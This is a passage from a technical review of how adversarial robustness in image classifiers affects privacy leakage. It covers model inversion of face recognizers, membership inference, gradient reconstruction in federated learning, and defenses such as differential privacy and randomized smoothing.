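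Across models, however, alignment predicted leakage poorly. Smith and colleagues fitted a regression with the alignment score as its only predictor to the same 16 models they used in their robustness regressions. The coefficient was positive, as expected, but the pseudo-$R^2$ was only 0.244 for those models and 0.085 for the 32 held-out ones. With the same attack and evaluator, their regression on robust and ordinary accuracy reached 0.818 and 0.598, although it had four predictors.

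Some of the failure may come from the leakage scores. The adversarially trained models had by far the highest alignment, but the standard evaluator gave them fairly low scores. The robust evaluator scored them much higher, but Smith and colleagues do not report a regression of its scores on alignment. NegLS on FaceScrub had an alignment score of 0.216, above the undefended ResNet-152's 0.144, even though the published attack mostly failed against it. The adaptive attack succeeded on most targets, so alignment indicated the risk better than the published attack did.

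Trap-MID is a counterexample. Its score on FaceScrub was only 0.011, but the adaptive attack reached 87.3%. The score describes the gradients only at the images one attack visits, and an attack with a different loss or step size can visit images where the gradients are more useful. Smith and colleagues say this dependence on the attack is the main reason that robustness, which they measure separately, predicts leakage better than the score does. Alignment also takes a lot of computation to measure, so they sampled 15 people and every tenth step.

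The score also leaves out things that affect whether an attack succeeds. A gradient can point entirely along the generator's directions and still lead to the wrong face. An attack can also succeed with a poorly aligned gradient, because the generator discards the unaligned part. For the undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, only about 2% of the squared gradient was aligned, yet the published attack succeeded 82.3% of the time.

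A rough calculation suggests why further alignment may add little. It assumes that a gradient consists of a useful part along the generator's directions and random noise spread evenly over all directions. Measured by squared length, the baseline of 0.058 means that only about 0.3% of the noise reaches the attack. At an alignment score of 0.144, the useful part is about five times as strong as the noise that reaches the attack. At 0.42, the score of the moderate robust model, it is about 60 times as strong. But an attack that takes many steps can average out much of the noise, so it may not need this improvement. Alignment could therefore be essential to inversion and still explain few of the differences between models that all have enough of it.

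### Adding robust features is a different experiment

The results of anti-adversarial training are strong evidence that pushing a model toward non-robust features reduces leakage to these attacks. It doesn't follow that adversarial training increases leakage compared with a standard model. A standard model already uses many recognizable features, and an attack with a good image prior can find them. Removing those features can stop the attack from working, but adding more may make no difference if the attack already succeeds on nearly every target.

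The results for face models fit this pattern. Moderate adversarial training nearly tripled the alignment score of a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, but the strongest version of Plug & Play did not produce closer likenesses from it than from the undefended model. Embedding distance did differ widely between the undefended model (0.712) and the anti-adversarial one (1.225).

A direct test would repeat Torp and colleagues' randomized design with adversarial training as the treatment. Researchers would stop training the standard models early enough to match the robust ones in accuracy. They would then attack all the models with and without a prior, since the theory predicts a larger effect without one.

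## Other privacy attacks on robust models

Besides reconstructing a typical member of a class, attackers can test whether a particular photograph was in a classifier's training data, or reconstruct images from the updates that participants exchange during joint training. Robust models usually leaked more private information than standard ones under these attacks too, but recognizable gradients explain only part of the evidence.

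### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a photograph, tries to find out whether it was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, membership reveals that a person was a patient there.

The simplest membership inference attacks rely on models being more confident about their training examples than about new ones. The attacker submits a photograph, reads the model's score for the correct class and guesses that the photograph was in the training set (a "member") if the score is above a threshold. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients. Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time.

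In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked models trained with six defenses. Three are forms of adversarial training, including Mądry and colleagues' PGD method. The other three are verified defenses, which compute a guaranteed limit on the loss within the perturbation budget and train the network to lower it. The researchers also designed attacks for robust models, including one that perturbs the photograph with PGD before reading the score and one that uses the guaranteed worst-case score from a verified defense.

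The table shows the highest accuracy that any of these threshold attacks achieved. Yale Face contains grayscale photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The budget was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
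| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Verified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Verified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

All three forms of adversarial training made membership easier to infer on every dataset. The verified defenses also did so on faces, but on Fashion-MNIST they reduced the attack's accuracy to near chance. Those models labeled only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, so they behaved similarly on training images and new ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to networks that were too small for such demanding training. They also trained a small verified model on a fifth of CIFAR-10. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defense to 78.5% at a perturbation budget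 of 0.75/255, then fell at larger budgets as the model stopped fitting its training data.

### Influence and poor generalization

Song and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives each training image more influence over the model, because the model must also fit the small region around that image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing ten training images at a time and retraining. Across the 60 removed images, the robust model's confidence in the correct label changed more than the standard model's.

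The robustness also generalizes poorly. Under attack, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model labeled 96.1% of its training images correctly but only 46.6% of the test images. This difference is enough to explain nearly all of the leakage. An attacker who perturbs each image and guesses "member" whenever the model still labels it correctly would be right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, or 74.7% on average, compared with 75.7% for the best threshold attack.

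Leakage also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Another experiment, however, suggests that robustness itself does not cause the leakage. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's outputs for original and perturbed images statistically similar. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy on test images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while attack accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, which means the attacks revealed almost nothing. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four percentage points. They leave open whether the conflict between robustness and membership privacy is fundamental.

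This mechanism has little to do with recognizable gradients. It also appeared in a model that identifies activities such as walking from 561 phone-sensor measurements rather than images. Adversarial training raised attack accuracy on that model from 55.4% to 60.1%. Lower accuracy on new data tends to weaken inversion, but it helps membership inference by making the training images stand out.

### When adversarial training lowers the risk

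Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proves that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk to membership privacy. The proof uses two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has $d$ features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier learns from $n$ examples by minimizing the loss $-y\,w \cdot x$, with each weight kept between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.

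Hayes measures the risk by the loss gap, the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples. For standard and adversarial training, the gaps are

$$r_{\text{std}} = K e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad r_{\text{rob}} = K\left(e^{-n(\varepsilon+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-n(\varepsilon-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $K = d\gamma\sigma\sqrt{2/(n\pi)}$. For a budget between 0 and $\mu$, the robust classifier has the larger gap whenever

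$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu\varepsilon}\log\frac{\mu+\varepsilon}{\mu-\varepsilon}.$$

For weak features with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, and a budget of 0.05, the threshold is about 110 examples. The formulas give the robust classifier a gap about 6% smaller than the standard classifier's with 50 examples, and about 40 times as large with 1,000. Both gaps shrink as the number of examples grows, but the standard one shrinks much faster. The budget effectively moves each feature's average closer to the point where its weight would change, so individual examples still affect the robust classifier at larger sample sizes.

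When the budget equals $2\mu$, the robust classifier has the smaller gap for every $n$. This result offers limited reassurance, because a perturbation of that size turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. According to the linear calculation in the theory section, adversarial training should then give these features no weight, so the classifier would learn nothing that it could leak. Hayes reports that classifiers trained with this budget were still accurate, which is hard to reconcile with that calculation.

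The amount of data had a similar effect with real images. With 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust ResNet-18 models resisted membership inference better than standard ones. With larger training sets, the standard models' loss gap and exposure to membership inference fell faster. Few developers would use a classifier trained on only 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so in practice this result supports Song and colleagues' finding.

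### Stronger membership tests

Average attack accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is barely more than 50% accurate. Newer studies therefore report the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

Researchers often use the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) to infer whether a photograph was in a model's training set. The attacker trains many models, half with the photograph and half without it, and records each model's confidence in the correct label. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to the confidences from each half and checks which distribution makes the target model's confidence more likely. This accounts for some photographs being harder to classify than others, which a single threshold ignores. On standard CIFAR-100 models,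 a basic threshold attack had an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 80.3% for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold attack identified 0.08% of the training photographs and LiRA identified 25.7%.

Those figures come from *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), which then compares standard and adversarial training using 128 models for each method. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results. AWP is a version of PGD training that also perturbs the network's weights.

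| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 92.8% | 0% | 8.2% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 96.2% | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| AWP | 93.2% | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 91.9% | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% |

All four adversarially trained models leaked more than the standard one, but the least robust of the four leaked the most. AWP's result varied by about 3.5 points between target models, so the difference between AWP and standard training could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 34.2% of members for standard training, 68.6% for PGD and 39.9% for AWP. AWP was also the most robust model on that dataset.

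In the CIFAR-10 table, the methods rank in the same order by leakage as by overfitting. The gap between accuracy on training images and on new images was smallest for the standard model, at 7.2 percentage points, and largest for PGD, at 17.0. But five methods are too few to establish a pattern, and Li and colleagues found the accuracy gap to be a poor guide to leakage in other models. Across CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, the gap's correlation with leakage was 0.71 for an older attack but only 0.22 for LiRA.

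They prefer to explain the leakage by memorization, which is how much a model's output for an image depends on having trained on that image. A model can memorize a few odd examples and still generalize well, but adversarial training seems to make models memorize ordinary ones too. LiRA could hardly detect whether a standard model had trained on a typical picture of a raccoon, but it could with the robust models. It could already detect an unusual picture of a camel in the standard model's training data, and adversarial training made little difference.

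If memorization causes the leakage, reducing it should improve privacy without removing much robustness. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) penalized large differences in loss between training images, because models tend to memorize the images with the highest losses. For PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, the share of training images identified as members fell from 20.3% to 12.4%, and robust accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%.

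More recent work on membership inference gives reasons to read all of these percentages cautiously. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that researchers have overstated LiRA's effectiveness. Its advantage largely disappears when developers use standard measures against overfitting or start from a pretrained model, and its positive guesses become less reliable when members are a small share of the records tested. The standard and PGD-trained models in Li and colleagues' comparison fitted nearly all of their training images, so better-regularized versions of both might leak less. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that even models that generalize well can expose a small subset of their training data, so good regularization may not protect everyone.

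*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still repeats the 2019 result in its original form, describing a broad tradeoff in which membership leakage increases with robustness, whatever the defense. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't hold across different methods of adversarial training, though leakage tended to rise with the budget within a single method.

### Reconstruction from shared gradients

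Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, called a client. The client computes how the loss on a batch of its own images changes with each of the model's weights, and sends back this weight gradient. Because the weight gradient depends on the images, someone who controls the server can try to reconstruct them from it.

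This attacker has more information about individual images than someone who inverts a finished model, whose weights combine the effects of many images over many updates. Inverting a finished model usually yields a likeness of a class. A weight gradient comes from one batch at a known stage of training, so the attacker can try to recover the exact images, even if their class is as harmless as "bird". The client's main protection is the size of the batch, because the server receives only an average over all the images in it. Earlier attacks searched for images that would produce the same weight gradient, and they recovered clear pictures only from batches of a few images.

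Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, designed a two-step attack for larger batches. The first step recovers each image's feature vector $r_i$, the list of values in the layer just before the output. Let $p_{j,k}$ be the model's score for class $k$ on image $j$. In a batch of $N$ images with different labels, the gradient for the output weights of image $i$'s class is

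$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[-(1 - p_{i,y_i})\,r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{j,y_i}\,r_j\Big].$$

If the first term dominates, the attacker can read $r_i$ directly from the gradient, up to scale. This is difficult when the model is confident. If the correct class scores 0.99, the image contributes only $-0.01\,r_i$, and one other image with a score of 0.2 for that class would outweigh it. In adversarial training, the client computes the gradient on images that PGD has perturbed to lower the correct class's score. If that score falls to 0.3, the image contributes $-0.7\,r_i$.

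In the second step, the attacker searches for an image whose features match the recovered vector. Engstrom and colleagues had already shown that such a search produces recognizable pictures from robust networks but not from standard ones. The attacker obtains the perturbed version of the client's image, which looks almost the same as the original.

Zhang, Chen and Li tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in batches of 256. They recovered about 3,500 of the feature vectors almost perfectly with a robust ResNet-18, but fewer than 1,000 with a standard one. Larger training budgets made recovery easier. Many images reconstructed from robust models clearly showed the object, sometimes with details such as the branches around a bird, while those from standard models were meaningless patterns.

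They also measured quality with LPIPS, an image distance meant to match human perception, with lower values for closer copies. Their attack averaged 0.4424 on a robust ResNet-50 with batches of 256. The best earlier method had scored 0.4840 on the same architecture with batches of 8. The two results differ in both attack and training method, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

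The test also favored the attacker. The derivation assumes that no two images in a batch share a label, which the researchers say generally holds for random batches. But in a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, more than a fifth will share a label with another image in the batch. The researchers tried each photograph in five batches and kept the best result, which would hide most such failures. A real client usually sends an image's gradient as part of whatever batch the image is in.

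Attacks on shared gradients have since improved. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes methods that use generative image priors, recover large batches and combine information from several rounds of training. A good prior narrowed the difference between robust and standard face recognition models, and it might do the same for gradient attacks. Network design also affects whether these attacks succeed. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), an attack on two Swin networks succeeded from any starting image, but on three other designs it recovered the content only when it started close to the original image. This is probably because those three networks' weight gradients contain too little information about the image. If so, a better prior would not help much.

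### Which results share a cause

Like model inversion, the second step of the federated attack works because robust networks rely on recognizable features. Memorization cannot explain the result, because the 5,000 photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the networks had not trained on.

The first step instead results from the low scores that adversarial training produces on perturbed images. Overfitting would probably make this step harder, because a model that has learned to resist attacks on its own training images should give those images higher scores, so the shared gradient should contain less information about each one. The CIFAR-10 model that still labeled 96.1% of its training images correctly under attack is an example of such a model.

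Membership inference on robust models relies on overfitting and memorization, so it can work even when inversion does not. Inverting Torp and colleagues' model with shuffled labels revealed no likeness, but the model had memorized 99.6% of its labels. Someone who had a photograph and its assigned label could therefore infer membership by checking whether the model returned that label, and would be right about 99.7% of the time.

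Model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries, is harder to classify. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) found that copies of robust models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with the original that copies of standard models did, using less than three quarters of the queries. They suspect that adversarial training changes the decision boundary and the scores in ways that help the attacker. This explanation requires neither recognizable gradients nor overfitting.

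## Attempts to make models both robust and private

To make a model both robust and private, researchers have mainly tried limiting what it can learn from each training image or hiding small changes in its answers. Studies of both approaches report some success, but none of those described here measures both robust accuracy and vulnerability to model inversion on the same model.

### Differential privacy

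Differential privacy limits how much any one training image can change the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one image, and let $A$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ is the privacy budget, and a lower value means stronger privacy. Most papers write it as plain $\varepsilon$, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures of the guarantee.

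The usual training method is DP-SGD. It computes a separate weight gradient $g_i$ for each image in a batch of $B$ images, shortens any gradient longer than a clipping bound $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

Clipping limits each image's influence on the update, and the noise hides most of what remains.

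### Private training can make a model easier to fool

DP-SGD includes no defense against adversarial examples, and early tests suggested that it makes models more vulnerable to them. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. The private model, with a privacy budget below 5, labeled 96.5% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the standard model. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private model and 80.4% for the standard one, widening the gap from 2.6 to 19.5 percentage points.

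With a large clipping bound, however, some of their private models seemed to resist strong attacks better. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, argue that this robustness was probably an illusion. A model can have gradients that are useless to an attacker and still be easy to fool, which is called gradient masking. They therefore also tested the models with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits, with changes measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

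| Network and training | Boundary Attack success, change of 1 | Boundary Attack success, change of 2 | Change needed to fool the model every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, standard | 27.5% | 79.4% | 1.21 |
| LeNet, private, $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 1$ | 38.5% | 75.7% | 1.06 |
| LeNet, private, $\sigma = 3$, $C = 10$ | 91.5% | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Custom network, standard | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| Custom network, private, $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 1$ | 21.6% | 70.9% | 1.37 |
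| Custom network, private, $\sigma = 2$, $C = 10$ | 98.3% | 100% | 0.29 |

PGD never reached full success against the custom network with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 10$, regardless of the number of steps, but the Boundary Attack fooled that network almost every time. The results for $C = 1$ are mixed, and the private custom network was more robust than the standard one on two measures. Private training does not always reduce robustness, but it reduced it greatly when heavy noise was combined with a large clipping bound.

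*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly cites Boenisch and colleagues for a rise in membership inference from 19% to 95% under private training. Those figures match Boenisch and colleagues' Boundary Attack results, so they concern adversarial examples, not privacy.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound contains a term that grows with the privacy noise and with the square root of the number of training steps. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a private model must be less robust than a standard one.

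### Tuning for robustness

Bu and Zhang (2022) reply in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that the earlier studies used poor training settings. The clipping bound and the learning rate don't affect the privacy budget, so a developer can tune both for robustness without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Their best results come from a network pretrained on public ImageNet pictures, which they kept fixed while training only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. The private models in the table have a privacy budget of 2, and robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack.

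| Training of the final layer | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private, adversarial | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Not private, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Not private, adversarial | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

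Two models with the same privacy guarantee and nearly the same accuracy can differ by almost 70 percentage points in robust accuracy. With adversarial training, adding the privacy guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by about 3 points and robust accuracy by 13 points at a perturbation size of 8/255. At that size, the private adversarially trained model was about as robust as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without a privacy guarantee, which scored 53.5%.

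These results are good, but they cover a favorable case. The privacy guarantee applies only to the CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier learned mostly from public data. Bu and Zhang's comparison also includes only gradient-based attacks, so it lacks a check with one such as the Boundary Attack that doesn't use gradients.

Results on faces were much worse. Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a ResNet-18 to detect smiles in CelebA faces. With privacy budgets from 2 to 8, the model was 80.1% to 88.5% accurate, compared with 91.9% without privacy. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was about 1% for both the private and standard versions. Bu and Zhang had not tuned these models carefully for robustness, but the test provides no example of a face model that is both private and robust.

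Bu and Zhang ran no privacy attack, and their theory does not address inversion either. It concerns a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other, in which training can move only the threshold between them. Clipping stops the more spread-out class from dominating the updates, which can make the threshold more robust. Because every feature keeps the same weight throughout training, the analysis cannot show whether private training moves a model toward visible features or away from them, which is what inversion depends on.

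### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) presented an early design intended to provide both differential privacy and provable robustness. A simpler algorithm from 2021, DP-Adv, replaces each training image with one adversarial example and then runs DP-SGD as usual. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024), Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis tested DP-Adv on a small four-layer network, measuring both accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy.

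| Dataset | Privacy budget | Perturbation budget | Private only, unaltered | Adversarial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | 0.25 | 94.7% | 99.1%, 94.6% | 94.7%, 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | 81.9% | 85.7%, 76.7% | 72.5%, 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 54.6% | 66.0%, 33.7% | 43.1%, 24.4% |

Adding privacy to adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 23 points and robust accuracy by 9 to 30 points. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell by 23 points. It fell by only about 3 in Bu and Zhang's tests, probably because their network already had good features from public data. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by about 9 points here and 13 in their tests, where the models were more robust before privacy was added.

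In return, the combined method protected against membership inference. On CIFAR-10, the attack stayed close to random guessing against DP-SGD, with or without adversarial examples, while adversarial training alone eventually made membership easier to infer than no defense. Thakkar and colleagues used a simple threshold attack and reported its average accuracy, so a stronger test such as LiRA might still identify some training examples. They did not test model inversion.

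*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* also leaves open whether DP-Adv keeps the formal privacy guarantee, because training creates many adversarial examples from each image, and together these might reveal more than the original would. The usual accounting seems to cover this. At each step, the adversarial example depends only on one original image, its label and the current model, and DP-SGD clips the resulting gradient before adding noise. One image therefore has no more influence on the step than in ordinary DP-SGD, and the privacy budget already counts every step. This argument fails if the network mixes information between images in a batch, as some common layers do. Using several perturbed copies of an image in one step would need more careful accounting and, according to the paper, much more time and memory.

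### When a class is one person

Even a sound differential privacy guarantee per image provides little assurance against inversion of a face recognition model, because differential privacy compares training sets that differ in one image. An inversion attacker wants to recover what all the images of a person have in common.

Suppose someone has 50 photographs in the training set, the privacy budget is 1 and $\delta$ is zero. Removing one photograph changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. To compare training with and without the person, remove the photographs one at a time and multiply the factors:

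$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{50}\,\Pr[A(D_{-50}) \in S],$$

where $D_{-50}$ is the training set without those photographs. The budget for the person is 50, and $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A positive $\delta$ makes matters worse because it accumulates too. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the added term exceeds 1 by the 13th photograph, and a bound on a probability that exceeds 1 is empty. The people in the usual CelebA experiments have about 30 photographs each.

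The guarantee no longer prevents a leak of that size, though the model may leak less. Such a guarantee permits attacks like Zhang and colleagues', which recovered class information from digit classifiers despite strict privacy settings.

A developer could instead treat all of a person's photographs as one record, clip their combined gradient and set a small privacy budget for each person. But a small budget would prevent the model from reliably recognizing people, which is its purpose. Suppose the model recognizes a new photograph of a person 95% of the time, and would give the photograph that person's label 0.1% of the time if it had never trained on them. Differential privacy then requires $0.95 \le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}} \times 0.001$, ignoring $\delta$, so the budget must be at least $\log 950$, or about 6.9. With a budget of 1, the model could recognize the person at most 0.3% of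 the time. A classifier with a class for each person can't hide whether it trained on that person, although it might still hide what they look like.

### Robustness as a privacy tool

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, leave training alone and change how the model answers. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing that classifies $N$ copies of each input with random noise of scale $\sigma$ and returns the most common label. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label has at most $p_B$, the answer is the same for every input within an $\ell_2$ distance of

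$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Robustness researchers use $R$ to prove that no adversarial example exists within distance $R$ of an input. Jin and colleagues interpret it as a privacy guarantee for the user's input, not the training data. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which input within that distance produced it, except with a small probability that the system's operator chooses. In a test on health records, an observer who knew everything about a patient except their age could use the model's answer to narrow the age to a range of 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing, the range grew to almost 30 years, and accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%.

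The protection against inversion is a side effect, which Jin and colleagues measured but did not prove. They used an attack that relies only on predicted labels. It makes small changes to a synthetic face and decides how to alter the face next based on which changes affect the label. If nearby inputs all get the same label, the attacker can't tell which way to go. They tested the attack on a face recognition network for 1,000 people from CelebA, targeting 100 of them.

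| Protection | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.08$ | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, lightest noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, heavier noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random wrong label for 5% of queries | 95.4% | 71% |

The smoothed results are for 100 noisy copies per query. At $\sigma = 0.1$, attack success was only 4%, but accuracy was presumably below the 81.6% at $\sigma = 0.08$. Going from 10 copies to 100 at $\sigma = 0.08$ raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered attack success by 4 points, but required ten times the computation.

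The accuracies look too high, because the unprotected model labeled all 1,000 test images correctly, while other CelebA models in these studies are about 84% accurate on new photographs. The test images may have come from the training set, in which case smoothing could reduce accuracy more on new images. The comparison with DP-SGD also doesn't test meaningful differential privacy, because the privacy budgets ranged from about 3 million to 115 million. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such budgets provide no privacy guarantee, and argue that stronger noise would have ruined the classifier.

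These results are consistent with the finding that robust models tend to leak more to white-box attackers. Smoothing leaves the weights unchanged, so an attacker who has them can skip the noise and attack the original network, which leaks as much as before. Averaging over noise hides label changes from someone outside the system, but it may help an attacker who has the model by making visible features easier to follow. When Peng and colleagues used it to clean up the gradient, their attack became slightly more successful on full-sized faces.

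An attacker without the weights might also get around the defense by training a copy of the model on its smoothed answers, then inverting the copy with white-box methods. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* already uses a substitute model in this way. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of copying on CIFAR-10 and found that smoothing limited it, at least partly by making the original model worse. The face experiment did not include an attack through a copy. Its results also omit robust accuracy and the size of $R$, so it's unclear how robust the protected face model was.

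### Compressing the last layer

Other new defenses target only inversion, so their effect on robustness must be assessed separately. *CALoR* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines three changes. It splits the final layer in two, with a narrow layer between the parts, so that less information about the image reaches the output. It puts a tanh function after the narrow layer, because the gradient of tanh almost vanishes for large inputs. It also fine-tunes the model to be slightly less confident, using the loss $a\,p_y^{\,b} \log p_y$, which is lowest at $p_y = e^{-1/b}$. With $b = 10$, the loss is lowest when the model gives its training images a score of about 0.90. An attacker who pushes the score toward 1 then goes past the scores that real photographs receive.

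Yu and colleagues use "robust" to mean resistant to inversion. Their main measures are attack accuracy and the distance between features, and neither measures whether small changes to an input can fool the classifier. A vanishing gradient could make CALoR look more private and more adversarially robust than it is, because it hinders both inversion and PGD. A white-box attacker could avoid this problem by using the values before the tanh function. NegLS also weakened the attacker's gradient, and much of its apparent privacy on FaceScrub disappeared under an adaptive attack.

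### What a fair test requires

To show that a model is both robust and private, robust accuracy and leakage have to be measured on the same trained model. A robust accuracy from one study can't be combined with a leakage score from another, because tuning alone can change the result. In Bu and Zhang's experiments, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 was 68.9% or 0.2% depending on the tuning, with the same method, data and privacy budget.

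The perturbation budgets in Torp and colleagues' regressions are too small to show robustness of any practical use. The budget should be larger, such as 4/255 or 8/255.

Researchers should adapt both the adversarial attack and the inversion attack to the model. To test robustness, they should use a gradient-free attack as well as PGD, and attacks that average over any randomness in the model. To test inversion, they should try other losses and step sizes, average gradients over altered copies, and bypass any layer that blocks the gradient. Smith and colleagues changed only the loss and the step size, which multiplied measured leakage on FaceScrub by 1.16 to 6.59. If a defense works by hiding outputs, researchers should test it with and without access to the weights and report the two results separately.

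More than one evaluator should score the reconstructions, including an adversarially trained one and, if possible, people. The comparison models should be equally accurate on new photographs, which usually means ending training early for some of them. Each method needs several training runs, because two undefended models with nearly the same training can differ by several points on both measures.

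Smith and colleagues' strong adversarially trained ResNet-152 for FaceScrub, with 89.1% accuracy and 12.8% robust accuracy at 0.031, is a concrete target for new methods. A method that matched both figures and clearly leaked less, under both evaluators and by embedding distance, would be good evidence that a model can gain privacy without losing robustness. A practical system would need much higher robust accuracy than 12.8%.

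### Is the tradeoff unavoidable?

The argument for an unavoidable tradeoff between robustness and privacy starts with a face recognizer's need for features that tell people apart. If small perturbations can reverse those features, the model is easy to fool. Otherwise, people can probably see the features, and an attacker with the weights and a good image prior can search for a face that has them. Anti-adversarial training, which gives up robustness for privacy, fits this argument, as do defenses that seemed to escape the tradeoff until someone attacked them properly.

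The argument that robustness makes a model easier to invert is weak where it assumes that robust features are visible, since a robust feature may mean nothing to a human viewer. But nobody seems to know how to train a face recognizer to rely on such features. An attacker could also use an image prior to keep the search among realistic faces, which would make it harder to protect privacy with them.

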